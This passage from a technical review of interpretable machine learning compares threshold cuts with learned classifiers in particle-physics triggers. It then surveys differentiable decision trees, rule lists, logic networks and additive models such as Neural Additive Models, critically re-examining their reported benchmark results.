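Li and Sun's first synthetic dataset is similar. Two of its four features have bell curves two standard deviations apart, one is a middle case, and one is an edge case. Averaged over ten runs, the parallel cuts kept 25,734 of roughly 50,000 signal cases and only 34 of the background cases. Their accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 88.3% for the sequential cuts.

One can predict the parallel result without training. Placing each cut where that feature's signal and background curves cross, and multiplying the four efficiencies, gives 51.6% of the signal, or about 25,800 cases. LCF therefore found cuts close to the best for each feature alone. Its accuracy was low because it required a case to pass all four cuts.

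The sequential result also agrees with the arithmetic if each mask removes every case that any earlier cut rejected. In the four-feature example, this gives the 88.5% in the table. A formula that Li and Sun printed for the mask removes only the cases rejected by the cut immediately before, which would give 85.0%. Their result is 88.3%, much closer to the first figure, so the masks probably accumulate.

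Much of the parallel strategy's loss thus comes from how it combines thresholds, and comparatively little from using them. The worst problem is that LCF optimises each threshold as if it were the only one, but then rejects any input that fails any one of them. Either changing this rule or training the thresholds for it removes most of the loss.

Accuracy penalizes strict cuts, though, and the parallel cuts often had higher significance in Li and Sun's tests. They attribute this to inaccurate parallel cuts always filtering out more events, and note that an ordinary classifier can be made equally strict by raising its working point. In the four-feature example, a sum strict enough to keep only 0.06% of the background still keeps 78.1% of the signal, compared with 50.1% for the four cuts.

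Real data from BESIII, a detector at an electron–positron collider in Beijing, allow a test where the thresholds stay fixed and only the combination changes. The detector's trigger, the electronics that decide which collisions to record, turns its signals into 48 yes-or-no conditions. In *Low-Latency Beam-Background Suppression for the BESIII Trigger System Using Machine Learning*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fed these conditions to a small network with two hidden layers. They compared it with the established trigger selection, such as requiring at least two long tracks and two hits in the time-of-flight counters. Both methods had to keep the same share of the wanted collisions, those that produce particles made of quarks.

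| Data sample | Wanted collisions kept | Background passed, established rule | Background passed, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks and timing, lower energy | 99.78% | 14.96% | 11.74% |
| Calorimeter, lower energy | 99.93% | 70.64% | 48.63% |
| Tracks and timing, higher energy | 93.82% | 60.53% | 48.86% |
| Calorimeter, higher energy | 99.41% | 53.14% | 21.47% |

The network passed between 19% and 60% less background than the established selections. Some of this improvement comes from the extra information in its 48 conditions, since each established selection uses only a few. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule as cleanly as the arithmetic does. Each condition is still a plain yes or no, but a reader can no longer easily tell which combinations of answers lead to acceptance.

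### What a box cannot express

With two features, a set of cuts encloses a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, though some sides may be missing. Unlike in a weighted sum, a strong value on one feature cannot make up for a weak value on another.

Suppose a case in the four-feature example lies 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 standard deviations on the signal side of the first three thresholds and 0.2 on the background side of the fourth. Counting the fourth distance as negative, the sum is 3.3, so for these bell curves the measurements are e^(2 × 3.3), or about 735, times as likely to come from signal as from background. The halfway cuts still reject the case because it fails the fourth threshold. Looser cuts would accept it, but they would also accept cases that are mediocre on every feature.

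With two features, the boundary of the summing rule is a diagonal line. A single box has only horizontal and vertical sides, so it either leaves out signal on one side of the line or takes in background on the other. Several boxes together can fit better. For example, a rule that requires any three of four cuts to be passed is equivalent to four boxes joined by "or", each ignoring a different feature. Enough small boxes can follow the diagonal closely in steps, but the reader then has a long list of boxes to check.

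Someone who knows the subject can sometimes avoid a diagonal boundary by supplying a better feature. The lender's 40% limit on the share of income spent on debt payments is an ordinary threshold when that share is a feature. If the features are monthly income and monthly debt payments instead, the same limit is a sloping line, which a box with separate limits on income and payments could not reproduce.

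How much a box loses therefore depends on the features. In *Machine Learning for Invisible Dark Boson Searches at the Electron-Ion Collider*, Mighty and Kanuganti (2026) simulated collisions between electrons and gold nuclei at a collider planned for Brookhaven National Laboratory. The signal was a hypothetical particle, the dark boson, that escapes the detector unseen. They compared boosted trees with boxes, using the same features, simulated events and measure of significance. To find the best box, they searched grids of up to 160 candidate values per feature from several starting points, which makes it a stronger baseline than the hand-picked cuts often used.

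With four measurements of the outgoing electron, the trees had no useful advantage over the box. Mighty and Kanuganti expressed the difference as a reduction in the weakest interaction with electrons that the search could detect. This reduction ranged from −0.23% to +0.16% across 11 masses for each of two types of boson. For one type, both methods improved significance by roughly 5% to 11% over the previously published cuts at some masses. That improvement came from optimising the selection again, for which a box was enough. The four measurements amount to only about two independent quantities, so a more flexible rule could gain little.

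Mighty and Kanuganti then added a fifth feature, t, which measures how much momentum the gold nucleus receives. For bosons with a mass of 10 GeV, signal and background now separated along a slope in the plane of t and the electron's sideways momentum. The trees beat the boxes in all ten repetitions for both types of boson, by 1.2% and 1.4% on the same measure, or about 2.5% and 2.8% in significance. Mighty and Kanuganti consider the slope consistent with this advantage but do not claim that it proves the cause. The simulation used the exact value of t and did not include a detector, and measurement errors might blur the slope.

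A gap of under 3% looks small next to the gap between cuts and boosted trees on the supersymmetry data, although AUC and significance at one working point are not directly comparable. On that data, the weighted sum, which has a single tilted boundary, did no better overall than the cuts, which form a box. The trees must therefore have used curved boundaries or combinations of features that neither rule can express.

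### The case for boxes

Physicists train most classifiers on simulated collisions and then apply them to real ones, where the efficiency may differ. To correct for this, they measure a scale factor, the ratio of the efficiency in simulation to the efficiency in real data. In *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2024) calls these measurements a significant bottleneck, because they require real data and physicists must repeat them for every new classifier. According to *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), the uncertainties of scale factors are often among the largest in an analysis.

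Hance and Robles suggest that the efficiency of a single box may be easier to calibrate, and they point out that the ATLAS experiment uses cuts to tell photons from particles that resemble them. This is plausible because a physicist can check the efficiency of each cut separately and, if the features are independent, multiply them to get the efficiency of the box. In the four-feature example, if the simulation places one signal curve 0.1 standard deviations too high, the real efficiency of that cut is 81.6% instead of 84.1%, and that of the whole box is 48.6% instead of 50.1%. Correlated features complicate the calculation, because the efficiencies no longer simply multiply.

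An experiment by the ATLAS Collaboration gives this argument some indirect support. It compared six neural networks that recognise top quarks from the sprays of particles they produce. One used 15 summary quantities and had about 133,000 adjustable parameters. The other five used the individual particles and had between 750,000 and 1.5 million parameters. The collaboration varied the simulated particles within their known uncertainties and measured how much each network's efficiency changed. The most accurate networks had the largest uncertainties. The experiment did not include a set of cuts, so it does not show how one would have compared with the networks.

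Hance and Robles also argue that a single connected region depends less on the details of the simulation, but they do not test this, for example by training on one simulation and evaluating on another. In a related result from the preprint, a network trained with cross-entropy on their bell-curve data accepted 50% of the signal at a working point of 0.9999969 and 40% at 0.9999994, so raising the threshold by a few millionths lowered the efficiency by ten percentage points. CABIN's effective working point was near 0.5, where few collisions score, so small changes matter less.

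This makes the ordinary network look more fragile than it may be. Near 1, a sigmoid turns large differences in its input into tiny differences in its output. In log-odds, the two scores are about 12.7 and 14.3, which are not especially close. Whether a small error in the simulation could cause such a shift depends on how the features enter the score, which can't be determined from the number of nines.

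The most practical argument for boxes is that they suit hardware triggers, because comparing a value with a fixed number takes about as little computation as any operation a trigger chip can perform. At the Large Hadron Collider, particle bunches cross 40 million times a second, and the first stage of the trigger has a few microseconds to select what to keep. According to *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (2026), the ATLAS and CMS experiments make this selection with programmable chips that carry out simple reconstruction and apply cuts.

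Networks have begun to fit within the same limits. CMS runs two in its hardware trigger, AXOL1TL and CICADA, which flag collisions unlike the ordinary ones they were trained on. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) reports that they were deployed in 2024 and that ATLAS added a similar trigger for 2026, but predicts that simpler cuts will remain the best choice in some situations. The main reason for adding these networks, according to *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026), is that nobody can recover a collision that the trigger has rejected. Cuts designed around expected particles may reject collisions that produce unexpected ones.

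Zhang and colleagues estimated that the BESIII network would have a delay of 35 nanoseconds on a programmable chip and use less than half of the chip's resources. The estimated delay doesn't include the time taken by the rest of the trigger, and they have not yet tested the network in the working system.

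## Decision trees and rule lists trained as networks

A classifier built from a single box makes one prediction for points inside the box and another for points outside. A decision tree divides the whole space of measurements into boxes, each with its own prediction. The path from the first comparison to a final prediction, called a leaf, is a list of cuts. A tree therefore contains several sets of cuts, and two of its boxes can use different cuts on the same feature.

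Decision trees are usually built greedily. An algorithm such as CART splits the data at the single-feature threshold that best separates the classes, then repeats the search in each part. It never revises an earlier split, even when a slightly worse first split would have allowed much better later ones. Gradient descent could adjust all the splits together, but it needs a gradient for every choice in the tree. Soft thresholds provide a gradient for comparing a feature's value with a threshold, but not for choosing which feature to compare. Methods for training trees and rules differ mostly in how they make that choice.

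### A leaf for every combination

Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales (2018), in *Deep Neural Decision Trees*, avoid choosing features at all. They divide every feature into bins and create a leaf for every combination of bins. To place a value x in one of n + 1 bins, separated by cut points β₁ to βₙ, they compute

bins = softmax((wx + b)/τ)

where w is the fixed list (1, 2, …, n + 1), b is the list (0, −β₁, −β₁ − β₂, …) and τ is the temperature. The output is a share for each bin.

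With cut points at 0.33 and 0.66, the three softmax inputs, before division by the temperature τ, are x, 2x − 0.33 and 3x − 0.99. For x = 0.5 these are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.51, so the middle bin, where x lies, gets the largest share. That share is 37% at τ = 1, 72% at τ = 0.1 and almost 100% at τ = 0.01. With a single cut point β, the share of the upper bin simplifies to σ((x − β)/τ), the ordinary soft threshold.

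Suppose the lender uses two features with one cut each, 40% for debt and three years for account age. With debt measured in percentage points and a temperature of 1, an applicant with 38% debt has a share of 0.88 in the low-debt bin and 0.12 in the high-debt bin. Suppose the same applicant has a share of 0.99 in the bin for older accounts. Multiplying the debt and account-age shares gives the applicant's share in each of the tree's four leaves.

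| | Older accounts | Newer accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Debt below 40% | 0.871 | 0.009 |
| Debt above 40% | 0.119 | 0.001 |

Each leaf has its own trainable class scores, and the applicant's result comes mostly from the top left leaf. A reader can draw the trained network as an ordinary tree, but it is less flexible than a CART tree. The same 40% cut applies to applicants with old accounts and those with new ones, while CART could pick 45% for one group and 30% for the other.

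The main problem is that, with one cut per feature, the number of leaves doubles with every feature added, from 4 for two features to 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. German Credit, one of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, has 20 features but only 1,000 applicants, so nearly all of those leaves would be empty. For datasets with more than 12 features, they trained ten trees, each on ten randomly chosen features, and took a majority vote. They acknowledge that this sacrifices interpretability.

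It didn't help accuracy much either. On the ten datasets where a single tree was enough, the new trees averaged 82.7% and greedy trees 83.1%. On the four that needed a forest, the averages were 64.3% and 83.6% respectively. The comparison with a neural network, which had two hidden layers of 50 units on every dataset, is harder to interpret. The network and the new method had the same accuracy on Poker Hand (50.0%), German Credit (70.5%) and Covertype (49.0%). Since 70% of the applicants in German Credit are good risks, both models may have done little more there than predict the more common class.

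Training can also push a cut beyond the range of the data, which stops the feature from affecting predictions. On a dataset about survival after breast cancer surgery, the network did not use two of the three features in any of the ten runs, including the one that a greedy tree ranked as most important. The network's accuracy was 70.9% and the greedy tree's was 66.1%, so two readable trees of roughly similar quality can rely on quite different features of the same data.

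### Hard splits from the start

In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trains GradTree, a decision tree that compares a single feature with a hard threshold at each node. Each node stores a threshold and a weight for every feature but uses only the feature with the largest weight. Each case follows a single path through the tree. Straight-through gradients allow training to change a node's feature or threshold despite these hard choices. The thresholds can differ between branches, and the number of leaves depends on the tree's depth, not on the number of features.

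Marton gives an example of such a tree for simulated bank customers, with three conditions that a customer can check in seconds. It refuses credit to anyone who already has a loan or whose balance is below 10,354.5, and it approves the rest if they are older than 26.5.

GRANDE, the second model in the thesis, combines many such trees and gives each tree a weight that depends on the case. For a given applicant, a few trees may account for most of the result, so a reader could start with those. Marton presents this as a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

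Marton reports state-of-the-art results for these methods on tabular data. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) got much worse results for the single tree on 42 standard datasets, giving every method the same tuning budget. They scored the methods by macro F1, which combines, for each class, the share of cases assigned to the class that belong there and the share of the class's cases that the model finds. Macro F1 then averages over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

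| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GradTree | 62.16 |
| CART, a greedy tree | 73.48 |
| GRANDE | 76.17 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 78.78 |

GradTree scored 11 points below the greedy tree it was meant to improve on. On a second collection of 38 tasks, it did slightly better than CART, with an AUC of 0.698 against 0.668 on the yes-or-no tasks, but both were far below CatBoost's 0.850. Some caution is warranted because Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez were promoting their own method, but they also tried to repair GradTree. Relearning the scores at its leaves raised macro F1 by less than one point, as did the best alternative way of calculating gradients, so the splits themselves are the most likely weakness.

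Joint training may also help less than it seems. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez point out that when researchers could compute the best possible tree, greedy trees were often optimal or close to it.

### Soft trees that mix every feature

Another approach keeps the whole tree soft. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a deep network, then trained a tree to imitate its outputs. The network can label extra data for the tree, which helps because trees usually generalise less well than deep networks. The tree then replaces the network and makes the final predictions alone. It doesn't explain the network, because it works in a completely different way.

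In a soft tree, each node computes a weighted sum of all the features and sends a share

σ(α(w·x − c))

of the case down one branch and the remainder down the other. Here w·x is the weighted sum, c is the threshold and α is the steepness. The final prediction mixes all the leaves, each in proportion to the share of the case that reaches it.

Such a tree is hard to read. A node that mixes features has a threshold for their weighted sum but none for any single feature, just as the lender's points system had no fixed debt limit. The tree also applies these sums one after another. For 8-by-8 images of digits, a tree six levels deep has 63 nodes with 64 weights each, or 4,032 weights. Each case is also split across all the paths. If every node on the most likely path sends 70% of the case down that path, only 12% (0.7⁶) reaches its leaf, and the other 63 leaves share the remaining 88%.

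Qiqi Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, tackles the mixing of features. The method converts the weights at a node, ignoring their signs, into shares ρ that add up to 1. The effective number of features is then

1/(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …)

Two equal shares give 2, and shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.5. During training, a penalty on evenly spread shares pushes each node towards relying on a few features. Unlike the common L1 penalty on weight size, this penalty can't be reduced by shrinking all the weights by the same factor.

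| | Wine: features per node | Wine: accuracy | Digits: features per node | Digits: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain soft tree | 8.94 | 100.0% | 45.28 | 92.3% |
| L1 penalty | 5.23 | 100.0% | 30.13 | 94.9% |
| Concentration penalty | 1.54 | 93.9% | 9.06 | 94.6% |
| Neural network | – | 100.0% | – | 96.9% |

The new penalty concentrates the weights. On Wine, which has 13 features, it lowered accuracy by six percentage points, though that is only two more mistakes on a test set of about 36 wines. On Digits, it raised accuracy, but slightly less than the L1 penalty did. Yang set the strength of the new penalty to 5 on Wine and 0.1 on Digits but kept L1 at 0.1 on both, so a stronger L1 penalty might have narrowed the gap in concentration.

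Nodes on Digits used an average of 9 features, but there are probably two kinds of node. The largest share held by a single pixel at a node averaged 70%, so the nodes can't all use about nine pixels equally. Both averages would fit a tree in which most nodes depend almost entirely on one pixel and about one in six remains spread over dozens.

### The cost of making a soft tree hard

For a person to be able to follow a soft tree, each node has to send the whole case down one branch and use a single feature. Moayyedi and Yang showed that sending each case down one branch loses almost no accuracy if the steepness rises during training, but their nodes still used weighted sums of features, and they used artificial data.

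Nobody seems to have measured the effect of cutting Yang's nodes down to one feature. On Wine, the top feature's share at a node averages 78%, so the other features could still change which way a case goes if it is near the threshold. Yang leaves this test to future work and argues that an advantage of keeping the tree soft is that people inspect the same model that makes the predictions. That is true, but people reading a soft tree have to take every leaf into account.

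GradTree needs neither change, since it already makes hard decisions on single features during training. It therefore avoids any loss from conversion, but its trees still scored low in the 42-dataset comparison.

### Learning a rule list in one go

A rule list classifies a case by the first rule, from the top down, whose conditions all hold. A case that matches no rule gets a default class. Older methods usually fix the thresholds in advance and then search for combinations of them. *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2025) learns the thresholds, the rules and their order together.

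Each rule has its own lower limit a and upper limit b for every feature. The degree to which a value x lies between them is

1/(1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t))

where t is a temperature that falls during training. Xu and colleagues combine these degrees with a weighted harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any condition that counts is close to zero. For example, two equally weighted conditions with degrees of 1 and 0.1 give 2/(1 + 10), or 0.18. A weight of zero removes a condition from the rule.

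With the plain harmonic mean, the gradients vanish once one condition fails completely, so training can't remove even a useless condition. Xu and colleagues add a small constant that keeps the result just above zero, and training then lowers the weight of a failing condition. Without the constant, the average F1 score was 0.33 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each rule also has a priority. Early in training, several rules share the decision, but for each case the final model uses only the applicable rule with the highest priority. In one run on heart disease data, that rule's share of the influence rose from 75% to 99% during training. Learning the order of the rules raises F1 by about 0.05 compared with fixing it in advance.

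The first rule in the list from the heart disease data predicts disease for patients who have no chest pain, at rest or during exercise, and whose ST depression, a measurement from an electrocardiogram, is between 0.88 and 5.24. The next rule predicts disease for women between 45.5 and 66.4 years old without chest pain. A doctor who can read these rules would probably wonder why the absence of chest pain counts towards disease, and might look at how the hospital selected these patients.

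A rule list is harder to read than it looks because its rules apply in order. The second rule applies only to patients who didn't match the first, and the tenth applies only to those who didn't match any of the previous nine, so a reader has to keep all nine in mind to understand it.

With ten rules per list, the method had an average F1 of 0.79 on 22 datasets. The best earlier neural method, RL-Net, reached 0.77, and a greedy rule list reached 0.75. On six datasets with more than two classes, the paper reports an average of 0.88, but the six scores it lists average 0.83. Recalculating RL-Net's average the same way lowers it from 0.82 to 0.75, so the new method still scores higher.

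Xu and colleagues' tables don't include any black-box models. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez included one, and measured a macro F1 of 65.83 for the method, 13 points below CatBoost and almost 8 below CART. They also found it less accurate than CLASSY, an older rule-list method that it had beaten in the original tests. The two studies used different datasets and different versions of F1. Xu and colleagues weighted the classes by size, so mistakes on rare classes count less. Still, the size of the disagreement suggests that the method's advantage over older rule lists depends heavily on the test.

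The rules have a median of 4 conditions, but a few very long ones raise the mean to 7.85. Four older search methods average between 1.8 and 2.9 conditions per rule.

### Why weights matter more than the rules

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested what makes several of these learners accurate. They kept the rules each method had found and relearned only the weights, which set how much each rule counts towards each class. For RRL, the most accurate of the earlier neural rule learners, this raised macro F1 from 67.00 to 71.34. Rules taken from random trees, with learned weights, scored 72.24, higher than every published rule learner of this type that they tested, even though no training had gone into choosing the rules.

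Li and Sun's parallel cuts had the same problem on a smaller scale. The thresholds were good, but the method combined them poorly. A rule list decides each case with only one rule, so if five rules each provide some evidence of default, it uses one of them, while a weighted sum can use all five.

Their method, FLARE, is based on this result. It describes each numerical feature with overlapping labels such as "young" and "middle-aged". Each rule adds a number of points to a class, multiplied by the degree to which the rule holds, and most rules have only one condition. FLARE reached a macro F1 of 77.67, about the same as a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and 1.1 points below CatBoost.

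### Small truth tables

*TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) also adds up weighted rules, but its rules can take more complicated forms. Each node in the network receives a few yes-or-no inputs, such as "debt below 40%", and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. A final layer adds up the node outputs and the original inputs, each with its own weight.

A node with k binary inputs can receive only 2^k combinations. After training, a program lists the node's output for each combination and then finds a short logical formula that gives the same outputs. For example, a node that has three inputs with a weight of 1 each and subtracts 1.5 outputs 1 when at least two of the inputs are true. Its formula is "A and B, or A and C, or B and C", which contains six conditions.

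The difficult part is choosing the k inputs. Each candidate has a trainable score s, and the network uses the k candidates with the highest scores. To calculate gradients, it replaces this choice with the shares σ(s/τ + c), where c makes the shares add up to k. Candidates that just missed selection therefore also get a gradient and can replace a selected input later.

The formulas get longer quickly as the number of inputs grows. Averaged over 28 datasets, a node with three inputs needs 3.0 conditions, one with four needs 5.6, and one with six needs 19.2. Soegeng and colleagues shorten them by ignoring combinations that never occur in the training data, which brings the average for six inputs down to 7.1. After this step, the formula matches the network only on combinations in the training data, although they describe the formulas as exact. The network and the formula could give different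 answers for a case with an unseen combination, unless the formula also makes the predictions.

They compared their method with TabM, a leading neural network for tabular data. The table shows the four shortest and the four longest of their 14 models for yes-or-no questions.

| Dataset | Conditions | AUC, TT-Sparse | AUC, TabM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 9 | 0.730 | 0.731 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 0.931 | 0.924 |
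| Diabetes | 14 | 0.821 | 0.796 |
| Blood donation | 15 | 0.755 | 0.719 |
| Income | 152 | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| Forest cover | 194 | 0.855 | 0.980 |
| Road safety | 236 | 0.776 | 0.885 |
| Jungle chess | 262 | 0.892 | 0.997 |

The readable model matches or beats the black box on datasets where a dozen conditions are enough. On the harder datasets (forest cover, road safety and jungle chess), it scores more than 0.1 lower and is far too long to read comfortably, so the method does not simply trade accuracy for readability.

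Someone has to fix the thresholds before training by turning each numerical feature into yes-or-no inputs. The network then learns which of these inputs to combine. All three researchers are affiliated with Implicant, a company that uses the method commercially.

### Weighted logic

Carrow, Erwin and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Reasoning Networks*, build a network in which every node is an "and" or an "or", with inputs between 0 and 1. An "and" node with weights w computes

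1 − w₁(1 − x₁) − w₂(1 − x₂) − …

and replaces anything below 0 with 0. If both weights are 1, inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. Halving the second weight raises the result to 0.8, because a shortfall in that input now matters less. A negative weight stands for "not".

Gradient descent trains the weights, and a separate bandit algorithm chooses which features enter the network. It tracks how useful each feature has been and balances reusing good ones against trying others. When training stops improving, the algorithm removes the inputs with low weights and draws replacements.

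On 22 datasets, the network's average AUC was 98.0% of a random forest's. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, reached 97.9%, and Carrow and colleagues call the results statistically similar. But the network beat XGBoost on only 5 datasets, lost on 11 and tied on 6. Against an additive network, which learns a separate curve for each feature, it won on none and lost on 20, yet a Mann–Whitney U test found no significant difference. That test ignores that both methods ran on the same datasets. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of the network losing all 20 untied comparisons would be about one in a million.

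The explanation for each case lists conditions that the case meets, 14.8 on average. The explanation for one Californian district that the network classed as having below-median house prices had eight conditions, including a median income between 2.192 and 2.578 and a house age above 26.5. Two of the eight, on bedrooms and occupancy, also appeared word for word in the explanation for a district with above-median prices, so they don't help a reader tell the two districts apart.

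Such a list also doesn't give the threshold at which the classification would change, because the program leaves out every part of the network's logic that is false for the case. A district with a median income of 2.1 would fall outside the listed range but would presumably still be classified as cheap, for reasons the list omits. Carrow and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

### Rules written after training

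In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) present a network that falls between interpretable design and post-hoc explanation. They first train an ordinary multilayer perceptron. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then converts the perceptron's last hidden layer into a longer list of learned features, only some of which are active for any one case. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features, so a reader can see exactly how much each one contributes.

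To interpret each learned feature, Elhadri and colleagues collect the training cases that activate it most strongly and run a separate rule learner to describe them. On Adult, an income dataset, the rule for one feature is a capital gain above 34,569. The rule for another describes women aged 18 or under who work less than 24.5 hours a week.

The accuracy is good for a model of this kind.

| Dataset | XNNTab | Original perceptron | Decision tree | XGBoost |
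|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Covertype | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gesture | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

These are macro F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. XNNTab does about as well as the perceptron inside it, so the autoencoder barely lowers the scores. Its gap to XGBoost on Covertype comes from the perceptron.

The rules are much less reliable than the weights. The capital-gain rule covers 153 of the 212 cases that strongly activate its feature. The rule about young women covers 236 of 978, and the display doesn't show what the other 742 have in common. The rules also leave out how strongly a feature responds, although the prediction depends on it. For some learned features, the rule learner finds no rule, but the network still uses those features. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and not always complete, although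 they class the model as fully interpretable in their tables.

XNNTab's final sum is exactly what the model computes, but the verbal descriptions of its terms are approximations. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation applies fully to those descriptions.

### How many conditions a person can read

A complete tree with three levels of splits has 7 thresholds and 8 leaves. With six levels it has 63 thresholds, and with ten it has 1,023. This growth matters less for understanding a single decision, because a case in a ten-level tree still passes only ten comparisons, but anyone checking the whole model before using it has to go through 1,024 leaves.

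Combining trees also makes single decisions hard to follow. A hundred trees with three levels each require 300 comparisons for one applicant, and the reader has to add up a hundred results. GRANDE's weights can show which trees matter most for that applicant, but the others still contribute.

Soegeng and colleagues use a limit of about 50 conditions, above which rule sets became unintelligible to readers in experiments. Only 4 of their 14 models for yes-or-no questions are below this limit, although the method can produce shorter ones with some loss of accuracy. The table gives the same count for the other models, calculated where necessary by multiplying the average number of rules by their average length.

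| Model | What it covers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Reasoning Network | One decision | 15 |
| XNNTab on Adult | One decision | 63 |
| XNNTab on Covertype | One decision | 253 |
| Small version of FLARE | Whole model | 46 |
| Neural Rule List with ten rules | Whole model | 79 |

The limit of 50 is a rough guide. Ten conditions in a fixed order may be harder to follow than twenty that each add points to a score, and the count doesn't reflect how familiar the features are. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, like Carrow and colleagues, did not measure whether people understand their rules.

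FLARE gives the clearest evidence of how adding rules affects performance, because Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested it at several sizes on the same 42 datasets. With 18 rules of one or two conditions, it had a macro F1 of 72.04, already most of the best version's score. With 33 rules, it reached 74.00, slightly above a full CART tree. The best version, which averages eight models of 120 rules each and so can have up to 960 rules, reached 77.67, 3.7 points above the 33-rule version.

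Even a short explanation from FLARE includes many rules that hold only weakly. The score of one 27-year-old in the Adult data starts at −1.13. Living outside a family adds 1.79 points towards a low income, and a postgraduate degree subtracts 0.73. A few more terms like these are followed by 28 rules that each hold to a degree of 0.10 or less, and a reader has to add those too to reach the final score of 2.85.

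## Additive networks: one curve per feature

Most of FLARE's rules test a single feature. If all of them did, a reader could group the rules by feature, add up the points within each group, and end up with one curve per feature instead of a long list. An additive model has this form from the start:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each curve f converts one feature into points. It can have any shape and can be a small neural network or a set of steps. The lender's points system was an additive model whose curves were straight lines. For yes-or-no questions, the logistic function usually turns the score into a probability.

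### Scoring one applicant

Suppose the lender trains an additive model to predict repayment. The constant is 1.4, and each curve is a set of steps.

| Feature | Value | Share of applicants | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Below 30% of income | 30% | +0.8 |
| | 30% to 40% | 40% | +0.3 |
| | Above 40% | 30% | −1.2 |
| Late payments | None | 60% | +0.6 |
| | One | 20% | 0 |
| | Two or more | 20% | −1.8 |
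| Account age | Under 3 years | 25% | −0.9 |
| | 3 to 10 years | 50% | +0.1 |
| | Over 10 years | 25% | +0.7 |

The applicant with 42% debt, no late payments and twelve-year-old accounts scores 1.4 − 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.5, which is an 82% chance of repayment. If the lender approves anyone above 80%, which is equivalent to a score of 1.39, this applicant gets the loan.

The debt curve drops by 1.5 points at a threshold of 40%. As in the points system, whether this changes the decision depends on the other features. With five-year-old accounts, the same applicant would need debt of 40% or less to get the loan. Someone with one late payment and two-year-old accounts can't get the loan at any level of debt, because even the best debt band only brings the score to 1.3.

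A curve without jumps can still have a threshold where it crosses zero. If the debt curve fell in a straight line from +0.8 at 20% to −1.2 at 60%, it would cross zero at 36%. This kind of threshold depends on the convention that each curve in the table averages zero over all applicants, so that zero means "no better or worse than average". With a different group of applicants, the lender would shift the curve up or down and adjust the constant to compensate. This would move the zero crossing without changing any prediction or the location of any jump.

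The range of a curve serves as the feature's weight. The range is 2.0 points for debt, 2.4 for late payments and 1.6 for account age. With a range of 2.0, moving from the worst band to the best multiplies the odds of repayment by e², or about 7.4. The range does not depend on how common each value is. The average size of the contribution, ignoring sign, does, and it is 0.72 points for both debt and late payments, so the two features have equal weight by that measure.

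### Neural Additive Models

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) gave each feature its own small network and trained all the networks together by gradient descent. After training, they subtracted each curve's average over the training data from the curve and added it to the constant, as in the lender's table.

Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth curves, which could hide a threshold. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 evenly spaced values of one feature, each with its own random probability of a "yes". A network with 1,024 ordinary ReLU units drew a fairly smooth line through this jagged pattern, even after 10,000 passes through the data. The network could have represented the jumps, but training didn't find them. (Agarwal and colleagues note that the problem disappears if every training step uses all the data at once.)

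Their solution is the exp-centred unit, or ExU, which computes

h(x) = f(e^w × (x − b))

where f is usually a ReLU capped at 1. The output is 0 below b, rises in a straight line to 1, and stays there, so each unit is a soft threshold made of straight lines. The slope is e^w, which makes steep slopes easy to reach. Raising w from 3 to 4 raises the slope from 20 to 55, at which point the whole rise takes 0.018 units of x. Training starts with w around 3 or 4, so the initial curve is jagged, and Agarwal and colleagues found this crucial for fitting jumps.

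Networks this flexible also fit noise. Agarwal and colleagues limit this by regularising the networks in various ways, such as switching off random units during training, and by averaging several separately trained models. They plot each model's curve as a faint line, so readers can see where the curves agree, and shade the background to show how much data each region contains.

On MIMIC-II, a dataset about deaths in intensive care, the ExU version learned jumpier curves than a version with ordinary units, but both had an AUC of about 0.829. (One passage in the paper instead describes its AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve.) Where one model shows a threshold and the other a slope, readers therefore can't use accuracy to decide which to believe. Agarwal and colleagues checked the curves with a doctor and report that two of the jumps, for bilirubin and a measure of lung function,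 reflect real patterns in the data.

*Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) argues that ExU units often fail to learn because e^w is always positive, so a unit without a bias outputs zero for every negative input. The paper replaces e^w with e^w − e^(−w), which can be positive or negative. Its argument leaves out the bias b, which can make the output start rising at a negative input. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) keeps ExU units but replaces the capped ReLU with smooth functions.

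### Explainable Boosting Machines

An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds the same kind of model from decision trees. Each tree uses only one feature, so the trees for a feature add up to a single stepped curve. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation in *InterpretML*, Microsoft's open-source package.

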